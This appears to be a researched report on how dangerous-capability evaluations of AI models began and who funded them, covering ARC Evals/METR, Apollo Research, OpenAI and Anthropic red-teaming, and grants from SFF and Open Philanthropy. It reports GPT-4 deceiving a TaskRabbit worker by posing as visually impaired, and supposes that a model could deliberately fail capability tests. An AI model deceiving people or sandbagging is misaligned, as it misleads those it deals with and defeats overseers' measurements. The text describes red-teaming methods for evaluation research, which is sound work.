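# Funding for dangerous-capability evaluations: did it come before or after the organizations that run them?

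## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how can its funding be dated?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a corporate network or helping a novice build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release, and independent organizations and government institutes run them too. Funding pays for staff, computing time and, in some studies, human volunteers. Whether foundations and governments provided money before the field existed or after others had built it depends a good deal on what one counts as an evaluation and as funding.

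*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an influential early definition. It focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lists nine capabilities that could contribute to it, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. Because of that assumption, the test covers only what the model can do, not whether it would do it.

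### From a threat to a decision

Beth Barnes, co-founder of the testing organization METR (ARC Evals until December 2023), explained the method to Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Testers begin with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. They work out what the AI would have to do for the story to come true, then turn one of those activities into a task they can code and run repeatedly. Each step makes the test somewhat less realistic. For example, testers can't test a model by asking it to carry out a real assassination.

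Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, were concerned about an AI system that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles it meets. Such a system would need accounts and money. One way to get them is phishing, in which an attacker tricks a person into handing over a password, so one of the tasks was to phish a volunteer.

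A plain chatbot cannot do this because it only replies with text. The testers used an LLM agent, which is a large language model (LLM) joined to software that lets it act over many steps. Open Philanthropy, the foundation-style funder now called Coefficient Giving, describes this software as a program that carries out the actions the model selects, returns the results to it and keeps a record of what has happened so far. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "agent" still had no widely accepted definition.

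The phishing agent ran on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to Open Philanthropy, it researched its target online, wrote a reasonable email and built an unconvincing web page. Kinniment and colleagues graded attempts as complete, partially complete or incomplete, and set the criteria for partial credit on each task in advance. This scale is coarse for harder tasks, which might take an agent hundreds of actions.

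How anyone acts on the grade depends on a policy. Thomas Broadley, then on the technical staff of ARC Evals, summarized one such policy in a talk. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out a higher safety level for any model that passed a test of autonomous replication or that increased the risk of misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would repeat its evaluations every three months, or sooner if "effective compute", roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had quadrupled. Broadley thought the policy fell short. He objected that nothing proved the replication test was the right one, and he considered his own organization's results only weak evidence that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own.

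Deciding what counts as a dangerous capability is difficult even when human performance is the standard. Barnes recalled giving one such task to a research engineer from Anthropic, who scored zero after spending the whole session on an ambitious idea that failed.

Scores have become more detailed since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated attack on a corporate network that runs to 32 steps and would take a human, by its estimate, 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version managed 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no price for setting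 off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. The developer had already suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release, as Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Red-teaming is deliberate probing, by people or programs, to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or find its weaknesses. A red-teamer may have no fixed task or scoring scale, but red-teaming overlaps considerably with evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treats AI red-teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, and Broadley's slides describe ARC Evals as a "red team" evaluator of GPT-4. The field starts earlier if every kind of red-teaming counts than if only work with a defined task tied to severe harm does.

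Ordinary benchmarks are easier to distinguish from dangerous-capability evaluations, at least in principle. A benchmark is usually a data set, often of self-contained questions, and may measure an abstract skill without targeting any particular danger. Barnes described an evaluation as closer to a protocol, in which testers run the model on practice tasks, remove failures unrelated to its ability, run it on the real tasks and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. She also warned against interpreting a model's exam results like a person's. A medical exam is a fairly good indicator of how good a human doctor will be, but a much weaker one for a model.

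Funders don't always call these tests "evaluations". In 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for "benchmarks" that test LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks. Searching funding pages only for the word "evaluation" could therefore miss relevant funding.

Some evaluations test a model's values rather than its capabilities, such as whether it seeks power, resists being shut down or refuses harmful requests. Shevlane and colleagues call these alignment evaluations, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) groups them with capability tests as safety evaluations. Open Philanthropy excluded them from its 2023 call because it wanted to know how competently agents perform when they do not refuse. The two kinds of test can overlap, since a model that recognises a capability test could fail it on purpose, and its score would then partly reflect its willingness to perform.

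Some capability tests use human participants instead of an agent. In an "uplift" study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model. This label is unreliable too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that AISI uses the term for studies of how bad actors might exploit AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change from one model version to the next. A grant for "uplift research" might therefore pay for a dangerous-capability evaluation or for something else.

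### Who tests and who pays

Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace a developer's internal testing, because its researchers know the model's design and can examine the model more deeply than outsiders can through a public interface. Companies pay for this testing from their ordinary budgets, so it leaves no grant record.

Independent evaluators such as METR have to find their money elsewhere, and they need companies to give them access to models. When ARC Evals announced its first public report on the evaluations, it listed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Philanthropic funders usually make grants rather than test models themselves. They sometimes respond to an application and sometimes issue a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the work they want. Governments can require tests by law, buy them, or set up an institute such as AISI to run them, and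 they can do several of these at once.

The people in these categories overlap. Shevlane's co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, which then housed ARC Evals. In May 2023 the group was already urging policymakers to invest in outside evaluation and require external audits.

### Four dates for one beginning

Someone always pays for work, if only in wages, so in a trivial sense no evaluation has ever come before its funding. The question becomes interesting when "funding" means money from outside the company or group that does the testing. Even then, four different events could mark the start:

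- The first work done, meaning the earliest test that fits the definition.
- The first outside money to a group that did such work, whatever the money was for.
- The first grant whose stated purpose is evaluation.
- The first named funding category, meaning a public call, heading or budget line under which a funder says it will pay for evaluation.

A hypothetical group receives a grant for AI safety research in January and runs its first dangerous-capability test in October. The following April, a foundation gives it money specifically for evaluation, and a year after that the foundation publishes a funding call. The group's funding could correctly be dated to nine months before the first test (the research grant), six months after it (the evaluation grant), or eighteen months after it (the call).

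One practical reason to expect such gaps is that a small team could plausibly start without a grant for evaluation and then need one to run more realistic tests. Broadley said that he had replicated most of ARC Evals' technical report in a week and that many experienced software developers could do the same, though making evaluations reproducible was hard. Barnes thought the most realistic version of a test might be a task lasting several weeks and costing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing alone.

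A research priority becomes a funding category only when an organization offers money for work on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts "System Evaluations" first in its chapter on risk assessment, which makes the subject a research priority but not, by itself, a funding category.

### Why the dates blur

A group applies for a grant, and the funder decides, pays, and publishes a notice, possibly months after the first conversation. If the notice gives only its publication date, the funding looks later than it was. Publication dates can also make evaluation work look later than it was. Shevlane and colleagues reported in May 2023 that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, but ARC Evals published its first report on the methods only later that year. Comparing a publication date for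 either the funding or the work with a decision date for the other can create a false lead of several months.

Web pages also change. Open Philanthropy held a webinar about its call on November 29, 2023, so the call was public by then. The call's web page now has a note from July 2024 saying that the call has closed, another from February 2025 pointing to a newer call, and a third about the funder's change of name. Its main text refers to METR, a name that ARC Evals took only in December 2023. At least some of the text is therefore later than the call, and the current wording is weak evidence of what the funder was saying in November 2023. Archived copies are better evidence where they exist.

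General-support grants are hard to classify because the funder doesn't tie the money to a project. The organization may spend part of it on evaluations even if the public description of the grant doesn't mention them. Such a grant belongs under the second kind of date only if the organization was already testing models or began to do so while the money lasted. Leaving these grants out makes philanthropy look slower than it was, but counting all of them as evaluation funding credits funders with a purpose they may not have had.

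### Leading, trailing and causing

Funding came before the work if the chosen funding date is earlier than the date of the first work, and after it if the funding date is later. The comparison means little unless both dates are named, because a general-support grant may have come before the work and a public call after it. If one event is known only to the year and the other happened in the same year, their order is unknown.

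Neither result shows what caused what. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an organization that adopts AI and then performs better. The improvement may instead come from other changes at the same time or from unusually motivated staff. In the history of evaluation funding, AI progress is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. Open Philanthropy began its 2023 call by citing the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4, and that progress gave testers reason to worry whether or not grants were available.

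The order of events can also mislead about cause. Researchers may start a project because they expect a grant, so the money can explain the work even though it arrives later. An early grant may go to people who would have run the same tests without it. Better evidence would be a founder's account of why the group started, or a change in hiring or choice of projects after the money arrived. Private contact between funders and evaluators complicates even that evidence. In the acknowledgements for its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy thanks Barnes and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, for comments on an earlier draft, so people who ran evaluations contributed to the call before it was published.

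## What did AI companies test for before outside money arrived?

AI companies were testing their own language models for harm years before Open Philanthropy's call for proposals in November 2023. At first they looked mainly for offensive or misleading text. By 2021 OpenAI was also checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Specialists in chemistry, biology and nuclear risks helped test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

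### GPT-2 and convincing fakes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did in the meantime.

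OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They divided possible attackers into three levels of skill, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups. Some people on the forums were discussing misuse, but few seemed to have the skills or plans to carry it out. The staff said state-sponsored groups would be much harder to spot.

Four outside institutions also studied the model. A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and checked whether each resulting model's output stayed consistent with the ideology it was trained on. The researchers had no direct way to score ideology, so they examined the distinctive keywords in each model's output and how cleanly the texts sorted into topics. They concluded that GPT-2 learned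 the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. People found hand-picked stories from a mid-sized version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, close to the rate for the real articles. In a follow-up, they stopped hand-picking the best samples because a real disinformation campaign might produce text automatically. The largest version then had only a small advantage over the next largest, and readers often explained away the mistakes they noticed.

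Both studies examined what a malicious user could get out of GPT-2, which is also where a dangerous-capability evaluation starts. The Cornell study also compared the model against a human standard. But the harm they studied was persuasive text, and neither tested whether GPT-2 could help someone break into a computer or make a weapon.

### Codex and the first tests of attack skills

That changed with Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT models trained further on public computer code. OpenAI tried to get Codex to write malicious code and reported the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021). The model did poorly at injection attacks, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database or operating system. But it easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a directory, which is an ordinary function but also a component of ransomware.

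OpenAI then tested whether Codex could find security flaws in software. It did worse than rudimentary scanning tools, and the testers found no case where it gave better or faster results. For phishing messages, it had no advantage over ordinary language models. OpenAI concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to making malware, though it expected more powerful models to change this.

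These are probably the earliest published company tests that fit the definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation reasonably well. They were loose by later standards. OpenAI described the malware results in words, without a fixed set of tasks or a success rate. It did measure another security problem, which was Codex accidentally writing unsafe code for ordinary programmers. The testers asked for routine encryption code and counted clearly insecure settings, such as keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Codex models of every size often chose such settings.

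A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the reasoning behind OpenAI's approach. In hazard analysis, a method from safety-critical engineering, engineers list what could go wrong with a system, then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. They normally know roughly what their system can do before they start. Nobody knew this about large language models, so the team evaluated Codex's abilities first.

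Codex handled problems with two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more. It could not design software from a general description of a large system, such as the requirements for an aircraft. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. They graded severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each combination corresponded to a decision, ranging from stopping operations to accepting the risk without review.

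The team rated the risk that Codex would help someone build an aerospace or weapons system as 1E (catastrophic but improbable), which made it acceptable with management review. They rated biased code as 2B (critical and probable), which meant stopping operations to fix it. Biased code ranked as more urgent only because Codex was too weak to build weapons systems. A better model could reverse that ranking, so the team called for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities. This was a year before Anthropic tied its own safety levels to capability tests.

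### Attacks on a larger scale

Much of the red-teaming that companies published in 2022 focused on offensive content. In February of that year, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its image generator, DALL-E 2, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. It opened the model to a limited group of users in April, as it later wrote in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The resulting risk document, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) credits to Mishkin and four colleagues, covered bias, harassment, disinformation and copyright, among other problems. OpenAI had chosen the testers for their expertise in particular fields, a method it would soon use again, but the harms in the document were far less severe than mass casualties.

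*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, tested a chatbot for offensive replies using a language model instead of human attackers. The chatbot was built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or harmless. The team prompted Gopher with little more than the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Gopher produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

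The team then used reinforcement learning to improve the questioner. Its reward rose with the classifier's confidence that a reply was offensive. A penalty kept the questioner from drifting too far from its starting point, since otherwise it might have just repeated one successful question. With the weakest penalty the team tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, so the high success rate came largely from repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

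Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 workers.

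Behind the assistant were models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed only the least harmful;
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it for answers people prefer.

The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no clear trend. Choosing among 16 replies gave the strongest protection overall, though often because the model evaded the question. When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, their agreement on which attacks had worked was only poor to fair.

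The most common attacks sought discriminatory remarks, hate speech, incitement to violence, advice on lying or cheating, and bullying. Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, but its researchers saw no attack that asked for a malicious program. Some workers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers could not be sure that those workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. They suggested asking outside organizations with the right expertise to test the models.

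### Specialists test GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting such specialists at about the same time, in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), as well as law, economics, education, healthcare and the study of disinformation.

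The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and later to versions with some safeguards. OpenAI started with a guess about where the worst risks lay, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted its plans. It repeated the process as it added safeguards. In one test, an expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with simple ingredients. An early version supplied steps and a chemical scheme, but the released version refused. OpenAI had collected extra training data to teach GPT-4 to refuse such requests.

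Early GPT-4 also answered a request for a detailed workflow for laundering money without detection. The testers found that it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, but was less useful where accuracy mattered because it tended to make things up. OpenAI called the exercise useful but not comprehensive, and it hand-picked the examples it published.

The choice of experts probably also shaped the results. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its recruiting likely favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies. Biology and nuclear risks may have been included partly because these groups were worried about them, regardless of what earlier models had shown.

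### When did the target move?

OpenAI was testing for cyberattack risks by July 2021, when the Codex paper appeared. It began testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks between August 2022, when it started recruiting specialists, and March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The August date covers the whole recruiting effort, so the biology specialists may have started later.

Testing for autonomous action dates from the same period. OpenAI said its experts helped assess "power seeking", a risk it expected to matter for much more advanced systems, and ARC Evals also tested GPT-4 before its release. Two months before Shevlane and colleagues published their definition, OpenAI also wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it was working with outside researchers to build evaluations for "dangerous capabilities" in future models.

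The change was uneven across companies. In 2022, after OpenAI had tested Codex on malware, DeepMind and Anthropic published large studies of insults and other harmful text, though they may have been running other tests in private. OpenAI added more dangerous targets but kept the older ones, testing GPT-4 for hate speech, bias and advice on self-harm as well.

### Who paid?

The companies paid for most of this work. Their employees wrote nearly all the papers, and some worked on several releases. Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, for instance, is an author of the GPT-2 report, the Codex paper, the hazard analysis and the DALL-E 2 risk document, and she co-led the report on GPT-4's risks. By then, an OpenAI employee was leading the company's expert red-teaming program. All of this came before AI companies made commitments on testing at the White House in July 2023.

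In Anthropic's study, Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At those rates, all 38,961 conversations would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000. That excludes computing, staff salaries and the higher hourly rate that a few workers received, but a company that could afford to train the models is unlikely to have needed a grant to pay the crowdworkers.

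There were two partial exceptions. OpenAI gave its academic partners on GPT-2 access to the model under a non-commercial agreement, and their universities presumably paid their salaries. Ethan Perez, who was at both DeepMind and New York University, thanked the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for fellowship support in his 2022 paper. So some of Open Philanthropy's money had reached a red-teaming researcher by February 2022. But the fellowship supported him rather than a specific evaluation, and his paper dealt with offensive replies and leaked data, so the money hardly counts as funding for dangerous-capability evaluations.

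### Was this just product safety?

A sceptic could say that none of this was dangerous-capability evaluation. The companies wanted products that would not embarrass them or hurt their customers, and they tested for the failures customers were likely to see. When they found a problem, they trained the model to refuse. A test that rewards refusal measures a model's willingness to do something harmful rather than its ability to do it. For example, the evasive models in Anthropic's study did well on harmlessness, but nobody established what they could do when they did not refuse.

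I think this is right about the two big red-teaming studies of 2022 and about DALL-E 2, and mostly right about GPT-2, unless disinformation counts as a severe enough harm. It is much less convincing for Codex, because OpenAI tested how well the model could write malware and find security flaws rather than whether it would refuse. OpenAI then compared the model with existing tools and drew a conclusion about what attackers would gain.

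The testing of GPT-4 falls between product-safety testing and dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI used much of what its experts found to improve refusals, which is product safety. But the experts also worked with early versions that would still answer dangerous questions, so a chemist could judge whether the answers were any good. It doesn't matter much that OpenAI was preparing a product for release, because dangerous-capability evaluations are often meant to inform release decisions.

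These early tests measured little. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave figures for how the model handled ordinary harmful requests. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, down from 6.48%. For dangerous chemistry, OpenAI published a prompt, the early model's answer in redacted form, and the final model's refusal. By contrast, in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI counted how many steps of an attack the model completed.

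## How did the first independent evaluation groups begin, and who paid for them?

ARC Evals was probably the first independent group to test leading language models for dangerous capabilities before their release. It began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that depended on donations. The first known grants to the testing team date from spring 2023, after it had tested GPT-4. Apollo Research, which launched in London in May 2023, had outside funding before it had any evaluation results.

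### A project inside a theory group

Paul Christiano ran ARC as a small organization for alignment theory. According to the organization's posts, including *ARC Evals is now METR*, ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and set up ARC Evals to explore how outsiders might test the most advanced models, while Christiano kept working on theory. The posts don't give the month Barnes started, but METR later called 2023 its first full year of operation, which fits a start partway through 2022.

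Barnes ran the project with a few employees and contractors and kept it largely apart from ARC's other research. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised her. On its early website, ARC Evals described its work as experimental and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. It had nevertheless tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. ARC published a post about both on 17 March 2023 (the date given on METR's *Research* page), three days after GPT-4 came out.

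### Could a model survive on its own?

ARC Evals focused on "autonomous replication", a model's ability to gather resources and copy itself. It argued that if a model with this ability also had harmful goals and could resist being shut down, nobody could put a clear upper limit on the damage.

Asking a model to do the whole thing would have been reckless, and the models of the time would have failed anyway, so the testers picked fairly basic tasks that seemed necessary for it, such as installing a copy of the best available open-source language model on a server. As an LLM agent, the model could propose running code on a remote machine or controlling a browser, and the testers carried out each action only after checking that it was safe and legal.

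The researchers simulated the result of an action if it could do real harm or would take too long. For example, when a model sent an email, a researcher received it instead of the real target and replied according to the experiment's instructions.

When a model got stuck, the testers looked for a pattern in its failures and made small changes to the prompt. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so testers have to try several to rule out a danger. ARC Evals had not tried fine-tuning, which is further training to fix particular weaknesses. Someone who stole or misused a model could fine-tune it, so the tests may have underestimated what the models could be made to do.

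With those limits, the team found that even the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication. Some of what they could do was still unsettling. *ARC Evals*, a profile that the charity Giving What We Can wrote for donors, describes the best-known case. GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, by pretending to be a human with impaired vision.

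ARC Evals wanted companies to act on these results. If a model could not replicate, its developer would have a simple, checkable argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If it could, the team suggested requirements such as strong protection against theft, close monitoring, and good evidence that the model reliably did what its developers intended. The team was also thinking about certifying companies that met such standards. A donor in 2023 was therefore paying for an attempt to set rules for AI companies as well as for the tests.

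### The first donations went to ARC as a whole

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and added $1.25 million over two years that November. It called both grants general support, and neither description mentioned evaluation. The first described work on alignment strategies that industry could adopt at the time and scale up to future systems, and the second described research on aligning AI with human interests. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database lists no other grants to ARC.

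Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave ARC more than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined, which came to $1,515,000. In the second half of 2022, he funded a round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which helps wealthy donors decide which organizations to support. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (SFF, 2022) lists a recommendation of $2,179,000 in general support for ARC from that round. A donation tracker summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists a further $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, though the tracker misses Open Philanthropy's larger grant and is clearly incomplete.

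ARC was free to spend this money on evaluations. Barnes and her colleagues needed salaries while they prepared and ran the GPT-4 tests, and every known grant to the team came too late to cover them. ARC's general funds are the most likely source. If so, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn helped pay for some of the first independent dangerous-capability evaluations, though they had not said they intended to.

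It is harder to say whether the money came before the team. ARC had the March 2022 grant by the time of the GPT-4 tests, but it may have hired Barnes before or after that March. The team probably already existed when the November grant came. Open Philanthropy may have known about the new project, since Karnofsky was connected to both organizations, but its public grant descriptions don't show whether this influenced the decision.

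### One large grant that is easy to count twice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made the first grant to the evaluation team by name in its next round, in the first half of 2023. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)", the largest single grant in the round.

Two other sources list the same money in parts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, funded the SFF round alongside Tallinn. Its *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a recommendation of $1,401,000 for the team. In a comment under Tallinn's post, *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), a reader copied out his ten largest donations of the year, including $1,846,000 for ARC Evals. The two amounts add up to $3,247,000.

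Adding all three figures gives $6,494,000, exactly double the real total. SFF's full list of grants makes this mistake easier by crediting the whole amount to Tallinn. SFF also did not publish the split between the two funders at the time. In November 2023 a commenter noticed this and proposed working out the split from the funders' own websites, and that method reconciles the figures above.

The SFF recommendations were public by 30 April 2023, when Austin (2023), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, posted the full table, including the $3,247,000. The Future of Life Institute published its page on 6 July, so anyone relying on that page would wrongly date the grant to the summer. SFF sometimes awards applicants a "speculation grant" before a round finishes and shows the amount in brackets. It shows none for the Evals Team, so there is no sign that the team got an advance. The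 decision therefore came between January and the end of April 2023, and the public learned of it about six weeks after ARC's post on GPT-4 and Claude.

The team must have applied earlier, possibly while it was still testing GPT-4 or before it started. The dates do establish that the tests were over before the money became public, and that at least some of the decision-making happened around the time GPT-4 was widely covered in the news.

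The $3.2 million grant could reflect the enthusiasm of one or two recommenders rather than wide agreement that evaluation deserved the money, because SFF designed its system to favour applicants that at least one recommender was excited about. Six recommenders each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. Software then allocated money in turns, using one recommender's estimates at a time, and the recommenders discussed the results and revised their numbers. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute chose how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

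The Future of Life Institute described the grant as funding a new team that was building capability evaluations and would later build alignment evaluations. It said the project would help people understand what dangerous misalignment might look like and how far off dangerous AI was, and would produce measurements that AI companies could "make commitments around". SFF called the same grant "general support", but the team's whole job was evaluation. This appears to be the earliest grant to an independent group with dangerous-capability evaluation as its stated purpose.

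In August 2023, the Longtermism Fund gave ARC Evals a much smaller grant of $220,000. Longview Philanthropy, which advises the fund's donors, recommended the grant because of the team's plan for contributing to AI governance and its "promising early progress" (*Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report*, 2023). The money was meant mainly for staff and possibly for computing. Giving What We Can thought ARC Evals could still use millions of dollars more over the following 18 months.

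### METR on its own

On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become a separate nonprofit. It took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December.

METR announced its biggest known funding a year later, in October 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. Canary was meant to develop and deploy evaluations that monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR would study how well models act as autonomous agents and help companies and governments run the tests, while RAND would focus mostly on misuse.

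The Audacious Project brings together large donors, including the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, most of whom also support causes unrelated to AI. Its other grantees that year included a forensic anthropology team in Argentina and a project on the Great Barrier Reef. These donors were different from those who had supported ARC, many of whom already gave to organizations concerned with AI risk.

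METR calls its share of the Audacious money its "first institutional-scale funding". The Future of Life Institute, also an institution, had put $1.4 million into the team in 2023, so METR is probably referring to the size of the funding. Its share was about five times the whole 2023 SFF grant, which in any case had gone to ARC as the team's legal home. By October 2024 the team had been testing models for roughly two years, so the money paid for a large expansion of well-established work.

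### Did METR avoid Open Philanthropy's money?

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but none of the known grants that named ARC Evals came from it. In an online discussion of the foundation's grantmaking, one critic claimed that ARC and METR had mostly avoided its money to limit conflicts of interest, and mentioned one between Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there. The critic thought the two groups had therefore taken a large share of the money available from other donors.

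This can't be true of ARC for the whole period, because Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million in 2022. The critic acknowledged that the conflict had not prevented funding that year. Another person in the same discussion contradicted the claim by listing METR among Open Philanthropy's main grantees in technical AI safety, but didn't name a specific grant.

The organizations overlapped. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its director of AI strategy while he advised METR without pay. He is also married to the president of Anthropic, whose models the team was testing, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR disclosed all of this in its profile of him, *Holden Karnofsky*, and a later version says that he "was" an advisor. Around December 2023, a commenter on another forum cited his marriage and Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC, and doubted that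 METR was independent. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

METR's public statements about independence mostly concern AI companies, not foundations. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and names more than a dozen supporters on its website. Open Philanthropy is not among them, but METR says there are "many others", so the omission proves little. Barnes also did not mention Open Philanthropy when she asked for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

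The donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round were Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Apollo, Palisade Research and SecureBio received recommendations from both men, while the fund lists Tallinn alone for METR. This is what one would expect if METR were avoiding Moskovitz's money, but dozens of other applicants were also listed with Tallinn alone, for whatever reason.

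The claim is plausible, but METR does not confirm it in these statements. Even without Open Philanthropy's money, METR would still have had a donor with a stake in a company it tests, because Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and Barnes wrote that no leading AI company had paid it to run an evaluation. At that time, METR would accept donations from the companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since tightened the rule and, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

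METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, both for formal evaluations and for its own research. Barnes listed this among the incentives that could conflict with its independence. Without free access, METR would have to pay to use the models, and some unreleased ones are not for sale. Independence also makes hiring harder. METR wants people who could work at AI companies, and Barnes said that because pay at those companies was soaring, the amount METR could raise limited how many it could recruit.

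Today METR relies mainly on donations. Besides the Audacious Project, it thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, among others. It also thanks AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

### Apollo Research starts with money in hand

Apollo Research announced itself on 29 May 2023 as a new "evals research organization". It began with eight people led by Marius Hobbhahn and wanted to audit the leading companies' models for deception. Apollo Research (2023) was worried that a model could appear to share its developers' aims while hiding from them that it did not.

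Deception is difficult to test directly, and a group that built a thoroughly deceptive model to study it might create the danger it was trying to prevent. Apollo planned to test first for the ingredients of deception: whether a model has goals, can reason about how to reach them, and understands its situation. The longer version of the launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research*, compares this to noticing that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but does not know how to build one. Apollo left open the possibility of later testing for deception itself in a carefully controlled setting.

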